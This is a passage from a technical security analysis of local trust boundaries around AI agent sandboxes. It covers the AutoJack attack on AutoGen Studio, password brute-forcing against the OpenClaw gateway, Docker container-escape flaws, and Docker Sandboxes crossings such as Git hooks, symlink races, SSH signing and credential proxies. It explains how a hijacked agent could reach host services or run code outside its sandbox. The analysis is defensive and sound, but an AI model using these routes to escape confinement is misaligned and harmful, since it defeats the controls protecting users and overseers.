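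Browser makers began with narrow fixes. Chrome blocked the ports that the two companies had used, but a tracker could get around this by choosing others. Chrome's developers also announced that they would disable the WebRTC technique in Meta's script, and within weeks the script had switched to another technique. DuckDuckGo added three Yandex domains that were missing from its browser's list of tracking domains. Brave already blocked requests to 127.0.0.1 but let through those to yandexmetrica.com, a domain that Yandex had pointed at 127.0.0.1.

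A broader restriction, Local Network Access, arrived in Chrome 142 in October 2025. Under the draft standard, WICG's *Local Network Access*, a public website needs the user's permission before it can connect to local addresses. The idea predates the disclosure, and Chromium's *Intent to Ship*, the Chrome developers' release notice, describes the restriction as a replacement for an earlier plan in which local devices would have opted in to such requests. Chao announced in *Intent to Ship* (January 2026) that Chrome would split the permission in two, one for loopback and one for other devices on the local network.

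The first version of Chrome's permission covered only ordinary web requests. Chrome added WebSockets, which keep a two-way connection open, in April 2026, according to Visualware's *Chrome 147+ Local Network Access & WebSockets* (2026). A July 2026 guide from OpenReplay still listed WebRTC, the technology Meta had used on more than 15,000 sites, as uncovered. Vlummens and colleagues had also found a WebRTC variant that got past Chrome's restriction, and ways to signal to an app through lookups of local device names. They saw no tracker using either. The permission also depends on people understanding the question, and some developers worried that the wording was hard to follow.

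In a test version of Android 17, Google proposed a stronger rule that would have let two apps communicate over loopback only if both declared a new permission. The rule is missing from Google's *Behavior changes*, the later list for apps built for Android 17. Google does now block loopback traffic between profiles by default, for all apps. This broke at least one legitimate product, an app that copies data between a user's profiles. Its maker, VentralDigital, now explains in *Inter Profile Sharing* how to grant an exception. Android 17 also has a separate local network permission, which covers communication with other devices, such as printers and televisions.

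The Android case differs from the password managers in that Meta's script and Meta's app were meant to connect to each other, so a password on the port would not have stopped them. Authentication protects a service from unwanted callers, but to stop two cooperating programs, the system has to block the connection. If an agent's sandbox shares the host's loopback, an agent that an attacker has taken over could similarly leak data through a cooperating program on the host. A separate network namespace would prevent this, but the browser restrictions wouldn't, because they apply only to web pages.

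### An agent under the user's own account

Neither study covers an agent that runs under the victim's own account, as a coding agent started from a terminal normally does. On Android the apps had different user IDs, and Bui and colleagues assumed that attacker and victim had different accounts. In their 2018 paper, they left attacks between one user's own applications to later work, remarking that desktop applications of the time would have little defense against them.

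Some defenses that worked in 2018 would be weaker against such an agent. 1Password's app accepted a connection only from a browser that had a known signature and belonged to the same user. An agent under the user's account automatically passes the ownership check, so only the signature check remains. Bui and colleagues warned against relying on that check alone, because an attacker can run a genuine browser and control it with a script. An unsandboxed agent can do the same, but it may not need to, because it can already read the user's files.

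## Web pages that reach an agent's local control port: AutoGen Studio and OpenClaw

On Android, Meta's and Yandex's scripts contacted apps that were listening for them, but a web page can also contact a local service whose developers never meant it to take commands from the web. In 2026, security researchers described two attacks of this kind on software for running AI agents. In the first, an agent opened a hostile page, which made Microsoft's AutoGen Studio start a program on the developer's computer. In the second, a hostile page ran in the user's ordinary browser and took over an OpenClaw agent by guessing a password.

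The attacker in these cases has no account on the victim's machine, unlike the coworker or guest in the password manager study. But the victim's browser runs on that machine, so when a script on the attacker's page connects to 127.0.0.1, the connection comes from the machine itself.

### Origin checks on WebSockets

Under the same-origin policy, browsers generally don't let a script from one origin read another origin's responses unless the other server permits it through cross-origin resource sharing (CORS). A page's origin is the protocol, host name and port from which the browser loaded it. Without the policy, any page could read the mail of a visitor who was logged in to a mail site.

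MITRE, which maintains the catalogue of software weaknesses, points out that these rules don't restrict WebSockets. A script can try to open one of these two-way connections to any server the browser can reach, including one on loopback. The browser sends the page's origin in the Origin header, and the server has to decide whether to accept the connection.

Servers that skip this check have been a known problem since at least 2013, when Schneider described the attack in *Cross-Site WebSocket Hijacking (CSWSH)*. MITRE later gave the weakness its own entry, CWE-1385. GCVE's *Missing Origin Validation in WebSockets* lists 77 vulnerabilities of this type, including one in Network-AI, an agent tool whose dashboard checked neither the origin nor a token.

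The check works against web pages because the browser sets the Origin header and a script can't change it. Programs other than browsers can send any origin, according to *CORS and WebSockets*. The Host check that NemoClaw relies on under Windows has the same limit.

### AutoJack

AutoGen Studio is a graphical interface for AutoGen, Microsoft Research's framework for systems of several AI agents. Developers use it to assemble agents, attach tools and run quick experiments. The tools can include MCP servers, which are programs that agents call through the Model Context Protocol. AutoGen Studio starts these servers as new processes on the developer's machine, so whoever controls AutoGen Studio's MCP endpoint can start programs there.

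In June 2026, Microsoft researchers published AutoJack, an attack on this endpoint. They built a small agent that summarizes web pages, ran it on the same machine as AutoGen Studio and gave it the address of a hostile page. The agent opened the page in a headless browser, which runs without a window. A script on the page then connected to AutoGen Studio on loopback port 8081 and sent it a command to start the Windows calculator, a harmless stand-in for malware. The calculator appeared on the desktop within seconds.

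A real attacker could post a comment on a legitimate news site with instructions that send the agent to the hostile page, so the developer wouldn't need to type in the address. The page's script then carries out the rest of the attack without the language model having to run a command. Microsoft notes that its prompt injection filter may catch the instructions that steer the agent but can't intercept the script.

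Three checks should have blocked the attack. One was supposed to limit AutoGen Studio to WebSocket connections from local origins. According to Microsoft, this check stops a hostile page in a person's browser but not one in a local agent's browser.

The second check was authentication. AutoGen Studio supported three login methods and enforced them in a shared component that ran before the rest of the application. That component skipped the MCP paths because it couldn't check the opening of a WebSocket the way it checked ordinary web requests. The MCP endpoint was supposed to authenticate those connections itself, but its code never did. Turning on login therefore protected the ordinary web interface but left the MCP endpoint open, with no indication to the developer that it was unprotected.

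Finally, the endpoint was meant to start MCP servers, but AutoGen Studio had no list of permitted programs and ran whatever command the caller sent, under the developer's account.

### How did the page pass the origin check?

Microsoft's explanation of the first failure is incomplete. The rule it quotes allows two origins, http://127.0.0.1 and http://localhost. Microsoft argues that anything the agent's browser loads "inherits the localhost identity" because the browser runs on the developer's machine. But a browser reports the origin of the page, wherever the browser is running. Microsoft puts the hostile page at an outside address, attacker.example, so a headless browser should have sent that address in the Origin header. AutoGen Studio should then have refused the connection, as Microsoft says it would for a person's browser.

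The researchers may have served the hostile page from the same computer. Microsoft calls the demonstration a "controlled local proof of concept" and shows the whole attack chain on one workstation. A page loaded from localhost would have had a local origin and could have passed the origin check. In that case, the demonstration wouldn't establish that a page on the open internet could also pass.

Alternatively, the code may not have enforced the rule properly. The two permitted origins have no port number, but AutoGen Studio serves its own pages from port 8081, which a browser would include in their origin. An exact comparison would have rejected requests from AutoGen Studio's own interface, so the code probably compared the origins loosely, if at all. If it checked only the start of the origin, it would also have accepted an outside site with a name such as localhost.attacker.example. Microsoft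 classifies the flaw as CWE-1385, missing origin validation, which is consistent with a check that was absent or ineffective.

One route that certainly works is to get the agent to run code, because a program that opens its own WebSocket can claim any origin. Microsoft's list of risky agents includes those with a tool for running code, but getting an agent to run code is a bigger step than getting it to load a page.

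The Hacker News (2026) examined two builds that contained the flawed endpoint and confirmed that the endpoint didn't authenticate callers and took its command from the request. The evidence for those two failures is good. On the origin check, the article repeats Microsoft's account, which Microsoft doesn't appear to have clarified, so it remains unclear whether a page from an outside site could have passed the check.

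### Who had the flaw, and what the fixes closed

AutoGen's maintainers fixed the endpoint in March 2026, in commit b047730 to the public repository. Microsoft presented the attack as research and reported no real-world use of it.

Microsoft also wrote that the endpoint was never in a release on PyPI, the public index most people use to install Python software. Its researchers had downloaded the stable release, 0.4.2.2, and found no MCP endpoint in it. But The Hacker News found the endpoint in two pre-release builds on PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. An ordinary installation skips pre-releases, so the people at risk were those who had asked for one or had built AutoGen Studio from its development code before the fix. In June, both builds were still on PyPI and no corrected build had replaced them, so their users had to get the fixed code from GitHub.

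The pre-releases might explain an inconsistency in Microsoft's report. Microsoft attributes the login exception for MCP paths to "the version on PyPI", but found no mention of those paths when it searched the stable package.

The first fix stops the WebSocket from accepting a command, so a page can no longer specify a program to run just by opening a WebSocket. A client now has to submit the command in a separate web request. The browser's cross-origin rules apply to that request but not to the WebSocket. AutoGen Studio stores the command under a random identifier. The WebSocket accepts only an identifier that matches a stored entry, and AutoGen Studio then removes that entry.

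The second fix removes the MCP paths from the login exception, so if the developer has turned on login, a caller must now log in before submitting a command. This works with the first fix because the login component can properly check an ordinary web request, and the identifier ties the WebSocket to that request.

Login is optional, however, and with it turned off, a program on the same machine could apparently still send both requests and start a process. Microsoft recommends a list of permitted programs to developers of similar tools, but doesn't mention one among the fixes to AutoGen Studio.

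Some of Microsoft's other advice would do little against this attack by itself. Listening only on loopback and blocking the port in the firewall keep other machines out, but the script connects from the developer's own machine. Microsoft also suggests putting an authenticating proxy in front of AutoGen Studio, but if port 8081 stays open behind the proxy, the script can connect to it directly, just as a host program can bypass NemoClaw's proxy and connect to Ollama. The advice to keep AutoGen Studio off any machine where an agent opens untrusted pages does break the attack chain. If the two must share a machine, The Hacker News recommends separate containers or virtual machines.

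### The OpenClaw gateway

OpenClaw, the agent that NemoClaw confines, also depends on a local WebSocket server. Its developers call this server the gateway, but it is unrelated to the OpenShell component of the same name. It listens on loopback port 18789 by default. It manages the user's conversations with the agent, stores settings and API keys, and relays commands to companion apps on the user's phone and other computers. Clients log in with a long random token or a password the user chose.

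*OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), a February report by the company Oasis Security, describes how a website could take over the agent. The user only had to visit the site in an ordinary browser while OpenClaw was running with a password. At the time, Chrome, Edge and most Firefox installations let a page connect to the gateway without asking the user.

*Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) traced the attack to three weaknesses. The first was an incomplete origin check. Each client sent the gateway its type, and the gateway checked the origin only if the type was web dashboard or web chat. Command-line tools and phone apps don't run in a browser, so the developers had seen no need to check them. But a script on a web page could send the command-line tool's type, and the gateway would then ignore the hostile site's address, which the browser still sent. In this case, unlike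 in AutoJack, the weakness fully explains how the page got past the check.

The gateway also treated every connection from a loopback address as local. A new device normally needed the user's approval, a step known as pairing, but the gateway approved local devices automatically, without notifying the user. It therefore handled a connection from the user's browser the same way as one from the user's command-line tool.

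The third weakness was that the gateway exempted loopback connections from its limit on password guesses and didn't record their failed attempts. It locked other clients out for five minutes after ten attempts in a minute. In laboratory tests, Luz's script made more than 300 guesses per second from a browser. At that speed, a list of 10,000 common passwords takes about half a minute, and a list of 100,000 takes about five minutes. At ten guesses a minute, the shorter list would have taken almost 17 hours, and the victim would have had to keep the page open throughout.

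### How serious the flaw was

The OpenClaw project's advisory, republished as OSV's *OpenClaw's browser-origin WebSocket auth hardening gap could enable loopback password brute-force chains* (2026), calls the flaw "serious, but conditional". An attack required the gateway to use a password rather than a token, the user to open a hostile page, and the password to be guessable.

The last condition matters a lot because eight random lowercase letters allow about 209 billion combinations, which would take about 22 years to try at 300 per second. Oasis wrote that a human-chosen password "doesn't stand a chance", which is fair for the common passwords in its lists but not for every password. Oasis sells software for controlling what agents can access, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger.

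The severity ratings also differ. Oasis reported that the project had rated the flaw high, but the published advisory rates it moderate. The advisory gives two scores, 7.5 out of 10 under one version of the standard scoring system and 5.7 under a newer one. The higher score is based on classifying the attack as coming over the network, and the lower on classifying it as local. Both classifications are defensible, since the attacker is on a remote website but the connection comes from the user's machine.

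An attacker who got past the password had an administrator's session. Oasis showed that its script could log in from an unrelated website and hold a conversation with the user's agent. The gateway's commands would also have let an attacker read old conversations, send messages through the user's chat accounts, change the agent's stored instructions and set up scheduled tasks that would continue after the page had closed. The attacker could also have sent commands to paired devices, subject to each device's own rules. The gateway hid stored secrets when a client requested its settings, but the attacker could ask the agent to look for other secrets, for instance in the user's Slack messages.

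### The fix, and other ways in

OpenClaw's developers released a fix in version 2026.2.25, within a day of Oasis's report. The gateway now checks the origin of every browser connection, whatever client type it reports, unless a trusted proxy forwarded it. The gateway also limits password guesses from browsers, even on loopback, and no longer automatically approves new devices for browser clients other than the dashboard.

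All three changes concern connections from browsers. The advisory mentions no change for other local programs, which can omit or falsify the Origin header and may still be able to guess passwords without limit. This matters mainly for programs that run under another account or in a sandbox that shares the host's loopback.

According to OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), the exception for trusted proxies let a page from an untrusted site get around the origin check by connecting through the proxy. The gateway then accepted the identity that the proxy had authenticated and gave the page an administrator's session. The login verified the user, but the gateway didn't check which page was using the connection. Version 2026.3.11 fixed this.

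A long random token would have defeated the password guessing, but an earlier flaw had let attackers steal the token. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains that OpenClaw's dashboard accepted the gateway's address from a link, immediately connected to it and sent the stored token. An attacker who got the user to click a prepared link could receive the token on their own server and use it on the real gateway. This worked even if the gateway listened only on loopback, since the user's browser made the connection. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* lists version 2026.1.29, released in late January, as the fix.

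Like AutoGen Studio, OpenClaw's browser relay, a separate local service, required authentication on only some of its endpoints. One endpoint required no token, so a website could potentially read cookies from the user's other tabs and run scripts in them, according to GitLab's *OpenClaw's Browser Relay /cdp websocket is missing auth*. OSV's *OpenClaw has auth inconsistency on local Browser Extension Relay /extension endpoint* (2026) records a second endpoint that accepted unauthenticated connections, although similar endpoints required authentication.

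### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has some permission and uses it on behalf of a party that lacks it. An attacker who gets a request to the program can have it carried out with the program's authority, without infecting the program or breaking into it.

Microsoft applies the term to the browsing agent in AutoJack. The attacker couldn't connect to the developer's loopback port, but the agent's browser could, and a page caused it to do so. AutoGen Studio was also a deputy, because it started programs under the developer's account for a caller that had no right to start them. In the OpenClaw attack, the user's browser made the connection, and the gateway treated the loopback address as a sign that the connection came from the user.

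Checking which program is calling would not have solved this. If OpenClaw's gateway had done so, as the better-designed programs in the 2018 password manager study did, it would have found a genuine browser running under the user's own account. The operating system can't identify which page in the browser requested the connection, but the browser can, and it sends the page's origin to the server in the Origin header. A service that browsers can reach therefore needs to check the origin even if it already identifies the calling process. It also needs some other check for local programs, because they can falsify the origin.

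Restricting the agent's files would not have stopped AutoJack either. Suppose the developer had limited the summarizing agent to a single directory but let it share the host's loopback. The agent could still open web pages, as its job requires, and its browser could still connect to port 8081, because a file restriction doesn't cover network connections. AutoGen Studio, which runs outside the sandbox, would then start the attacker's command. The sandbox limits the agent and the processes that descend from it, but this command would descend from AutoGen Studio, so it could read everything the developer can. In Microsoft's demonstration, the calculator's parent process was AutoGen Studio, not the agent's browser.

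Running the agent's browser in a separate network namespace would have stopped it from reaching port 8081, if any proxy carrying its traffic out also blocked loopback addresses, as OpenShell's does. Running AutoGen Studio under a separate, low-privilege account would have limited what the attacker's command could reach, but would not have blocked the connection.

A network namespace for the agent would not have prevented the OpenClaw attack, because the hostile page ran in the user's browser, outside any sandbox around the agent. As long as that browser could reach the gateway, only the gateway's own checks could have stopped the attack. The gateway also controls some of the agent's restrictions. According to GitLab, an attacker with the stolen token could change the sandbox settings and the rules for the agent's tools, and so could have loosened the agent's sandbox from outside.

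## Docker: an exposed control service, published ports and one virtual machine per agent

The Docker Engine has even more control over a sandbox than OpenClaw's gateway does. This background service creates, starts, stops and deletes containers in response to API requests from other programs. Many agent sandboxes run on Docker, so anyone who controls the engine can usually control the sandbox.

Programs on the host normally connect to the engine through a Unix socket, which a container can't reach unless someone mounts it inside the container. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that mounting the socket would give an agent full access to the user's environment. In August 2025, Docker disclosed that containers had another way to reach the engine.

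### CVE-2025-9074

CIRCL's *Docker Desktop allows unauthenticated access to Docker Engine API from containers* (2025) describes a flaw in Docker Desktop, Docker's application for running containers on personal computers. Any Linux container could connect to the engine without authentication at 192.168.65.7, port 2375, an address on Docker Desktop's internal network. Docker rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. It affected versions from 4.25 until Docker fixed it in 4.44.3.

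A separate network namespace didn't prevent this, because each container was also connected to Docker Desktop's internal network, where the engine was listening. Docker classified the flaw as CWE-668, the same category as NemoClaw's open Ollama port.

Docker Desktop has an option to open the engine's API on the host's loopback without encryption, but containers could reach the internal address even with that option off. Enhanced Container Isolation, an optional feature that restricts containers more tightly, didn't prevent this. Docker's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Container Escape Vulnerability* (2025), also said that an attacker didn't need the Docker socket, so users who had followed the usual advice not to mount it were still vulnerable.

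The engine carries out requests with its own permissions, so it can act as a confused deputy. A program that controls it can run commands in other containers, copy their files or delete them. It can also request a new container and choose which host directories the engine mounts in it. A hostile program in a container without access to the host's files could therefore use the engine to create a second container with access to them.

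How much of the host this exposed depended on the operating system. Docker Desktop runs the engine inside a Linux virtual machine, so an attacker could reach only the host files available to that virtual machine. On Windows with the WSL backend, a container could mount the host's drive with the permissions of the person running Docker Desktop. On macOS, a container could also take over the engine and the other containers, but the vulnerability record doesn't list access to the whole drive. macOS requires the user's permission before an application can open certain folders, such as Documents, which may have limited the damage. On either system, an attacker could reach any project directory the user had already shared with another container.

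The evidence that criminals used the flaw is weak. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded a working demonstration in August 2025. KEVIntel, a tracking service, listed the flaw as exploited that December, with 70% confidence, but noted that CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities didn't include it.

### Publishing a port into a sandbox

CVE-2025-9074 let programs inside a container control a service outside it. Publishing a port allows access in the other direction, from programs outside a container to a service inside it. Developers often do this, for example to view a website running in one. But some sandboxes contain a service that operates the sandbox itself, and publishing that service's port lets outside programs operate the sandbox too.

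DeerFlow, an open-source agent framework from ByteDance, controlled its local Docker sandbox through an HTTP API on port 8080. When its code published the port, it gave Docker a port number on the host but no address, so Docker listened by default on every network address the host had. *Loopback should be an explicit sandbox boundary* (hinotoi-agent, 2026) explains that other machines on the same network could then reach an API that the developers had treated as local.

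At the end of April 2026, DeerFlow's maintainers merged a fix that makes 127.0.0.1 the default address. The code still uses the wider setting when DeerFlow runs in a container and has to reach the sandbox through the host, because loopback alone could have broken those installations. Operators can also choose the address, and new tests cover each case.

The fix stopped other machines from connecting to the port, but any program on the host still can, whichever account it runs under, and so can a container that uses host networking. A web page open in a browser on the host can also try, though the browser's permission prompt or any origin check in the API may stop it. Under Docker Desktop, other containers can probably connect too, through host.docker.internal, a name that Docker provides for reaching the host. The changes that hinotoi-agent lists don't include a token or any other check on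 callers.

A caller that can run commands in the sandbox may gain the use of credentials as well as access to the files there. If a broker adds credentials to requests from the sandbox, it will add them to the caller's requests too, because it can't distinguish those requests from the agent's.

AgentScope, another agent framework, authenticates a similar connection. Programs on the host call the agent's tools over HTTP through a gateway inside the sandbox. The gateway requires a bearer token, and the framework generates a new one each time it initializes the workspace.

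### Docker Sandboxes

Docker also makes a product for agents, Docker Sandboxes, which people run with the sbx command. It runs each agent in its own microVM. By default, agents run commands and change files without asking for approval, because Docker considers the sandbox the safety boundary. The protection therefore depends heavily on what the user or the software lets through that boundary.

The table shows the main trust boundary crossings on a local installation. The last column covers ordinary programs that run under the user's own account. Some entries in that column are based on how accounts and files work, not on tests.

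| Crossing | What the agent can do | What the user's other programs can do |
|---|---|---|
| Engine inside the microVM | Start and control containers there | Control the same engine through a socket, at least in an early version |
| Credentials | Use them for approved services without reading them | Read them if sbx keeps them in a file |
| Workspace | Change the project's files, or only read them in clone mode | Read and change the same files |
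| Skills store | Read shared instructions, and change them if the user allows it | Change the instructions that agents will follow |
| ssh-agent socket | Get signatures made with the user's keys | Get the same signatures |
| MCP servers on the host | Call their tools | Run the same server programs directly |

stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* (2026) lists 12 vulnerabilities for the year, with an average score of 6.6. None of the descriptions involves an agent breaking out through its own kernel. Most concern files, sockets, credentials or network traffic that cross the boundary. Docker has been fixing such flaws quickly, so the details below depend on the version.

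### A separate kernel and engine

The agent has administrator rights inside its microVM and can install software, start databases and build containers. It does this on the microVM's own kernel and Docker Engine, which has no connection to the host's Docker Engine. In a test published by DZone, a user inside a sandbox found only 13 processes, all internal to the sandbox.

The private engine makes a mistake like CVE-2025-9074 much less harmful. If a container inside the microVM could reach that engine without a password, it could control only the containers in the same microVM, which the agent already controls.

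Host programs have more control over the microVMs. Rivet's *We Reverse-Engineered Docker Sandbox's Undocumented MicroVM API* (2026) describes a version from February 2026 in which a background program called sandboxd accepted requests to list, create and delete microVMs through a Unix socket in the user's home directory. Each microVM's engine also had a socket there. Rivet's developers used these sockets to run containers of their choice, which Docker's command-line tool didn't allow at the time.

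Rivet's example requests contain no credential, so file permissions were apparently the only protection. They can keep out another person's account, but any program the user runs could have started a container beside the agent or deleted the agent's microVM.

File permissions also protect a client only if it connects to the right socket. Before sbx version 0.53.0, an administrator could run sbx with settings that pointed to a directory another user controlled. That user could put false sockets and configuration files there, and might have been able to run commands as root. The flaw, CVE-2026-126329, has a severity score of 7.3. It resembles the server impersonation that Bui and colleagues demonstrated, except that the impostor supplies a socket file instead of claiming a port.

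Docker (2026) reports in its release notes that since version 0.51.0, clients on Linux and macOS check that the socket belongs to their own account before sending a request. Since version 0.54.0, sbx also ignores the settings that could misdirect it when it runs as root.

### Credentials and the host-side proxy

Most agents need a key for their language model provider, and many also need a GitHub token. Docker Sandboxes keeps these credentials on the host and, like OpenShell, gives the agent a placeholder. According to Docker's *Architecture*, a proxy on the host checks whether the network policy permits a request's destination, then replaces the placeholder with the real credential.

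The proxy adds keys only to HTTPS requests. It also applies the network policy to unencrypted requests, but forwards them without the key so that nobody can read it in transit.

An attacker who takes over the agent can't copy the key, but while the sandbox is running they can use it for anything the service permits. With a broad GitHub token, for instance, they could change any repository the token covers.

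On the host, the key's protection depends on where sbx stores it. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, sbx uses the operating system's credential store on macOS and Windows, and a desktop keyring on Linux. These stores can restrict which applications read the key. On a Linux machine without a keyring, such as a server, sbx saves the key in a file that any program the user runs can read.

Even with a keyring, another program running under the same account could probably use a key without reading it. Stored service keys are available to all of the user's sandboxes by default, so the program could use sbx to start a command in a sandbox and let the proxy add the key.

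Two flaws published in October 2026 show how a mistake in the proxy can undo this protection. The first involved sign-in tokens, which the proxy is supposed to hide from the sandbox when a provider returns them. The proxy matched the provider's host name case-sensitively, although DNS ignores case. A program in the sandbox could change the case of a letter, still reach the real provider and, if the user completed the sign-in, receive the tokens unmasked. In the second flaw, the proxy added the user's key but sometimes failed to remove another credential that the sandboxed program had supplied. Some services might accept that credential instead, which would send the request, and any private data in it, to the attacker's account.

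The same proxy can connect the agent to services on the host, but only on ports for which the user has added a rule. The agent uses the name host.docker.internal, which the proxy translates to localhost.

The example in Docker's *Develop and test locally* opens port 11434, Ollama's usual port. A rule for the whole port gives the agent access to Ollama's entire API. Docker's network policies can also match the path of a web request, so a user could allow prompts but block requests to delete models.

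Docker Sandboxes has a safer default than plain Docker for incoming traffic. When a user publishes a sandbox's port, sbx opens it only on the host's loopback addresses. Until version 0.53.0, though, a port whose number sbx had chosen automatically could reopen when the sandbox restarted, even if the user had closed it, because sbx kept the original request and applied it again. This could restore access that the user thought they had removed, but the flaw's severity score was only 2.4 because the port normally reopened on loopback.

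### Workspace files that run on the host

An agent has to change a project's files to be useful. By default, the `sbx run` command gives it direct access to the current directory, so every change appears on the host immediately. A user who runs the command in their home directory exposes everything in it, including any stored keys.

The agent can use these files to get code run outside the microVM. The version control program Git runs scripts called hooks at certain moments, such as just before it records a commit. An agent under an attacker's control could write a hook into the project's .git directory. The agent itself stays inside the microVM, but when the user later records a commit from an ordinary terminal on the host, Git runs the hook under the user's account.

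The script can now do anything the user's other programs can, such as read SSH keys or connect to unguarded loopback ports. The microVM and the proxy have worked correctly, but neither controls what Git does on the host.

Git hooks are easy to overlook because git diff, which displays changes to a project, doesn't include them. Build scripts can also run code that an agent has added when the user builds or installs the project. Some code editors run tasks from a project's settings when the user opens it, and configuration files for AI tools can contain commands that start automatically. Docker advises users to treat files changed in a sandbox like a contribution from a stranger and review them before running anything.

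Review is harder when a program runs the files on the user's behalf, as sbx did. Git's configuration can name another program for Git to run during ordinary operations. From version 0.31.0 until 0.50.0, sbx ran some Git commands on the host without disabling such settings. An agent with write access to the project could add one, and Git would run the agent's program the next time the user fetched changes from a sandbox in clone mode. From version 0.39.0, publishing a kit, a package of sandbox software and settings, could also start the program. The flaw, CVE-2026-121614, has a severity score of 7.1.

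Programs that retrieve credentials can create a similar opening. Instead of storing a key, a user can give sbx a command that prints it, and sbx runs that command on the host whenever it needs a fresh copy. If the program that the command runs is in the workspace, the agent can replace it with its own. Docker therefore tells users to keep these programs, and any files they load, outside directories that a sandbox can change.

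### Clone mode and its unguarded port

Clone mode addresses the problem of hooks and build scripts. It mounts the user's repository read-only, and the agent works on a private copy inside the microVM. The agent's changes reach the host only when the user fetches them, and any hook the agent writes stays in its copy.

Clone mode still lets the agent read everything in the original project directory, including files that Git ignores, such as the .env file where developers often keep passwords. To send any secrets it finds elsewhere, the agent needs an allowed destination or some other channel. Users can avoid this exposure by creating a sandbox without a host workspace.

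Until November 2026, sbx's clone mode let the user fetch the agent's changes by serving the private copy through a loopback port on the host that didn't authenticate callers. A program running under another account could download the repository and its history from that port, even if it had no permission to open the user's project files.

Version 0.54.0 replaced the port with a Unix socket that only the user's account can use. The port remains available for Git programs that can't use the socket, but Docker warns that turning it on exposes the repository to other local accounts. The socket keeps other people who share the machine from fetching the copy, but any program running under the user's own account can still fetch it.

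Even a correctly chosen mount depends on the code that shares files between the host and the microVM. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), an agent in versions 0.35.0 to 0.38.0 could write to some directories that the user had attached as read-only. They were read-only at the path the agent was meant to use but writable at another path inside the microVM.

A more serious flaw on macOS, CVE-2026-77179, scored 9.4. A program in the sandbox could delete a file while still holding it open, then replace the directory above it with a symbolic link, an entry that points to another location. When the file-sharing server on the host reopened the file, it followed the link. The program could then read and change files anywhere the server's account had access, and possibly run code on the host.

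Hard links, which give one file several names, can expose files outside the workspace even without a bug. If a file has one name in the workspace and another elsewhere, a change made through the first also appears under the second. Docker's file rules don't prevent this because they check only the path in the workspace.

### Shared skills and SSH signatures

Skills are instructions and scripts that an agent loads for particular tasks. Docker Sandboxes can keep them in a store on the host that several sandboxes share. If one sandbox can write to the store, a compromised agent there can leave instructions that an agent in another sandbox will read, even if the second sandbox has read-only access. Docker acknowledges that sandboxes sharing the store are in the same trust boundary, although they can't connect to each other over the network.

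Docker's description of the architecture and the main text of its security page give the default as read-only, but a diagram on the security page still gives it as read-write. Existing sandboxes keep their old setting until the user recreates them, so each one is worth checking.

The SSH connection gives the AI agent access to a service instead of files. Developers use SSH to log in to servers and to send code to sites such as GitHub. The program ssh-agent signs login requests with their private keys. Docker Sandboxes forwards the ssh-agent socket into the microVM by default if one is available, although newer kits must request it.

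The user's SSH keys never enter the microVM, but any process there can request a signature. A compromised AI agent could log in to any server that accepts the user's key, provided the network policy lets it connect. It could also sign a commit so that it appears to be the user's. As with the security keys that Bui and colleagues tested, the program that signs cannot check whether the user meant to approve that request. Some SSH agents can require confirmation each time, which helps if the user knows what the request is for. Users who don't need SSH can turn forwarding off.

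The user's other programs on the host can normally connect to the same socket without going through the sandbox, so moving the agent into a microVM doesn't protect the keys from them.

The code that carries socket connections out of the microVM has also had a serious flaw, CVE-2026-79994. It checked that a requested socket was inside a permitted workspace, then looked up the path again to connect. Between those steps, a program in the sandbox could replace one of the directories with a symbolic link and redirect the connection to another Unix socket on the host. If that socket belonged to the host's Docker Engine, the agent could have gained the kind of control that the private engine is meant to prevent. The flaw scored 8.7 and appeared in stack.watch's list in September 2026.

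### MCP servers outside the microVM

An agent in Docker Sandboxes calls its MCP tools through a gateway on the host. Some of the servers behind the gateway are on the internet. Others are local programs, and Docker's *MCP gateway* warns that these run on the host, outside the sandbox. If a local server starts a container, it uses the host's Docker Engine.

The agent can use any tool such a server offers, but it can't give the server arbitrary commands unless one of those tools accepts them. A tool that reads files can open files the agent couldn't reach from the microVM. The sandbox's network policy doesn't restrict the server's connections, because they start outside the sandbox.

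One of Docker's examples is Playwright, a server that controls a web browser. If a user registers it to run on the host, an agent could direct a host browser to a hostile page. That would recreate the conditions for an attack like AutoJack, even though the agent runs in a microVM. Browser permissions and the services' origin checks might still stop the attack.

By default, an agent can search all the servers registered for use with sandboxes and attach them itself, so a server registered for one trusted project may become available to an agent in another. Users can instead choose static mode, which limits a sandbox to the servers they name when creating it, or to none, though they can add more later. Organizations with a paid subscription can also set rules for individual tools.

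### Do the proxy and the gateway authenticate local callers?

Docker's documentation explains in detail what a sandbox can reach through the proxy and the MCP gateway, but it doesn't state whether either authenticates other programs on the host that try to connect.

Some evidence suggests that the proxy could be reachable. *Docker Sandboxes*, a set of unsigned notes from March 2026 based on observing the software on a Mac, reports that the proxy listened on a loopback port (63838 in the example). Requests left the microVM through an internal address, and the networking software forwarded them to that port. The notes don't mention a token or any other check. They describe an older version, and Docker may have changed this since.

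If the proxy accepted requests from any program, one running under another account could send a request and have the proxy add the user's key to it. The keyring wouldn't prevent this, because the proxy has permission to read the key. Users can set different rules and keys for each sandbox, so the proxy must match each request to a sandbox. It could do this by giving each sandbox its own port, but that wouldn't prove that a request came from that sandbox.

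An open gateway could allow similar damage. It holds the sign-in tokens for services such as Notion and uses them when an agent calls a tool. A host program that could call the same tools might read or change the user's documents without obtaining a token.

A test from a second user account on the same machine would help settle both questions. The tester would look for the ports that the proxy and gateway open, send a harmless request to each and check for a response. The tester would also have to check whether the proxy adds a credential to the requests it forwards, because forwarding other users' requests without one would be a much smaller problem.

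## Credential brokers and sandbox proxies on a developer's machine

Docker Sandboxes puts each agent in a microVM and keeps the keys in a proxy on the host. Other tools run both the agent and the broker on the developer's computer without a virtual machine. One command can start both, but the broker, which holds the real keys, shares a kernel and a file system with the agent, and usually a user account.

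### How credential injection works

Suppose a developer wants an agent to read the issues in a private GitHub repository, which requires a token. With a tool called fnox, the developer writes a rule that names the token, the host that may receive it and the request header it belongs in, then starts the agent with `fnox proxy run`. fnox's *Credential proxy* describes what happens next:

1. The broker fetches the real token from wherever the developer keeps it, such as the password manager 1Password, and holds it in memory.
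2. It starts a proxy on 127.0.0.1 and creates a temporary certificate authority (CA), which can sign the certificates that servers use to prove their identity.
3. It starts the agent with a placeholder in the variable GITHUB_TOKEN. Other variables give the proxy's address and tell the agent's software to trust the new CA.
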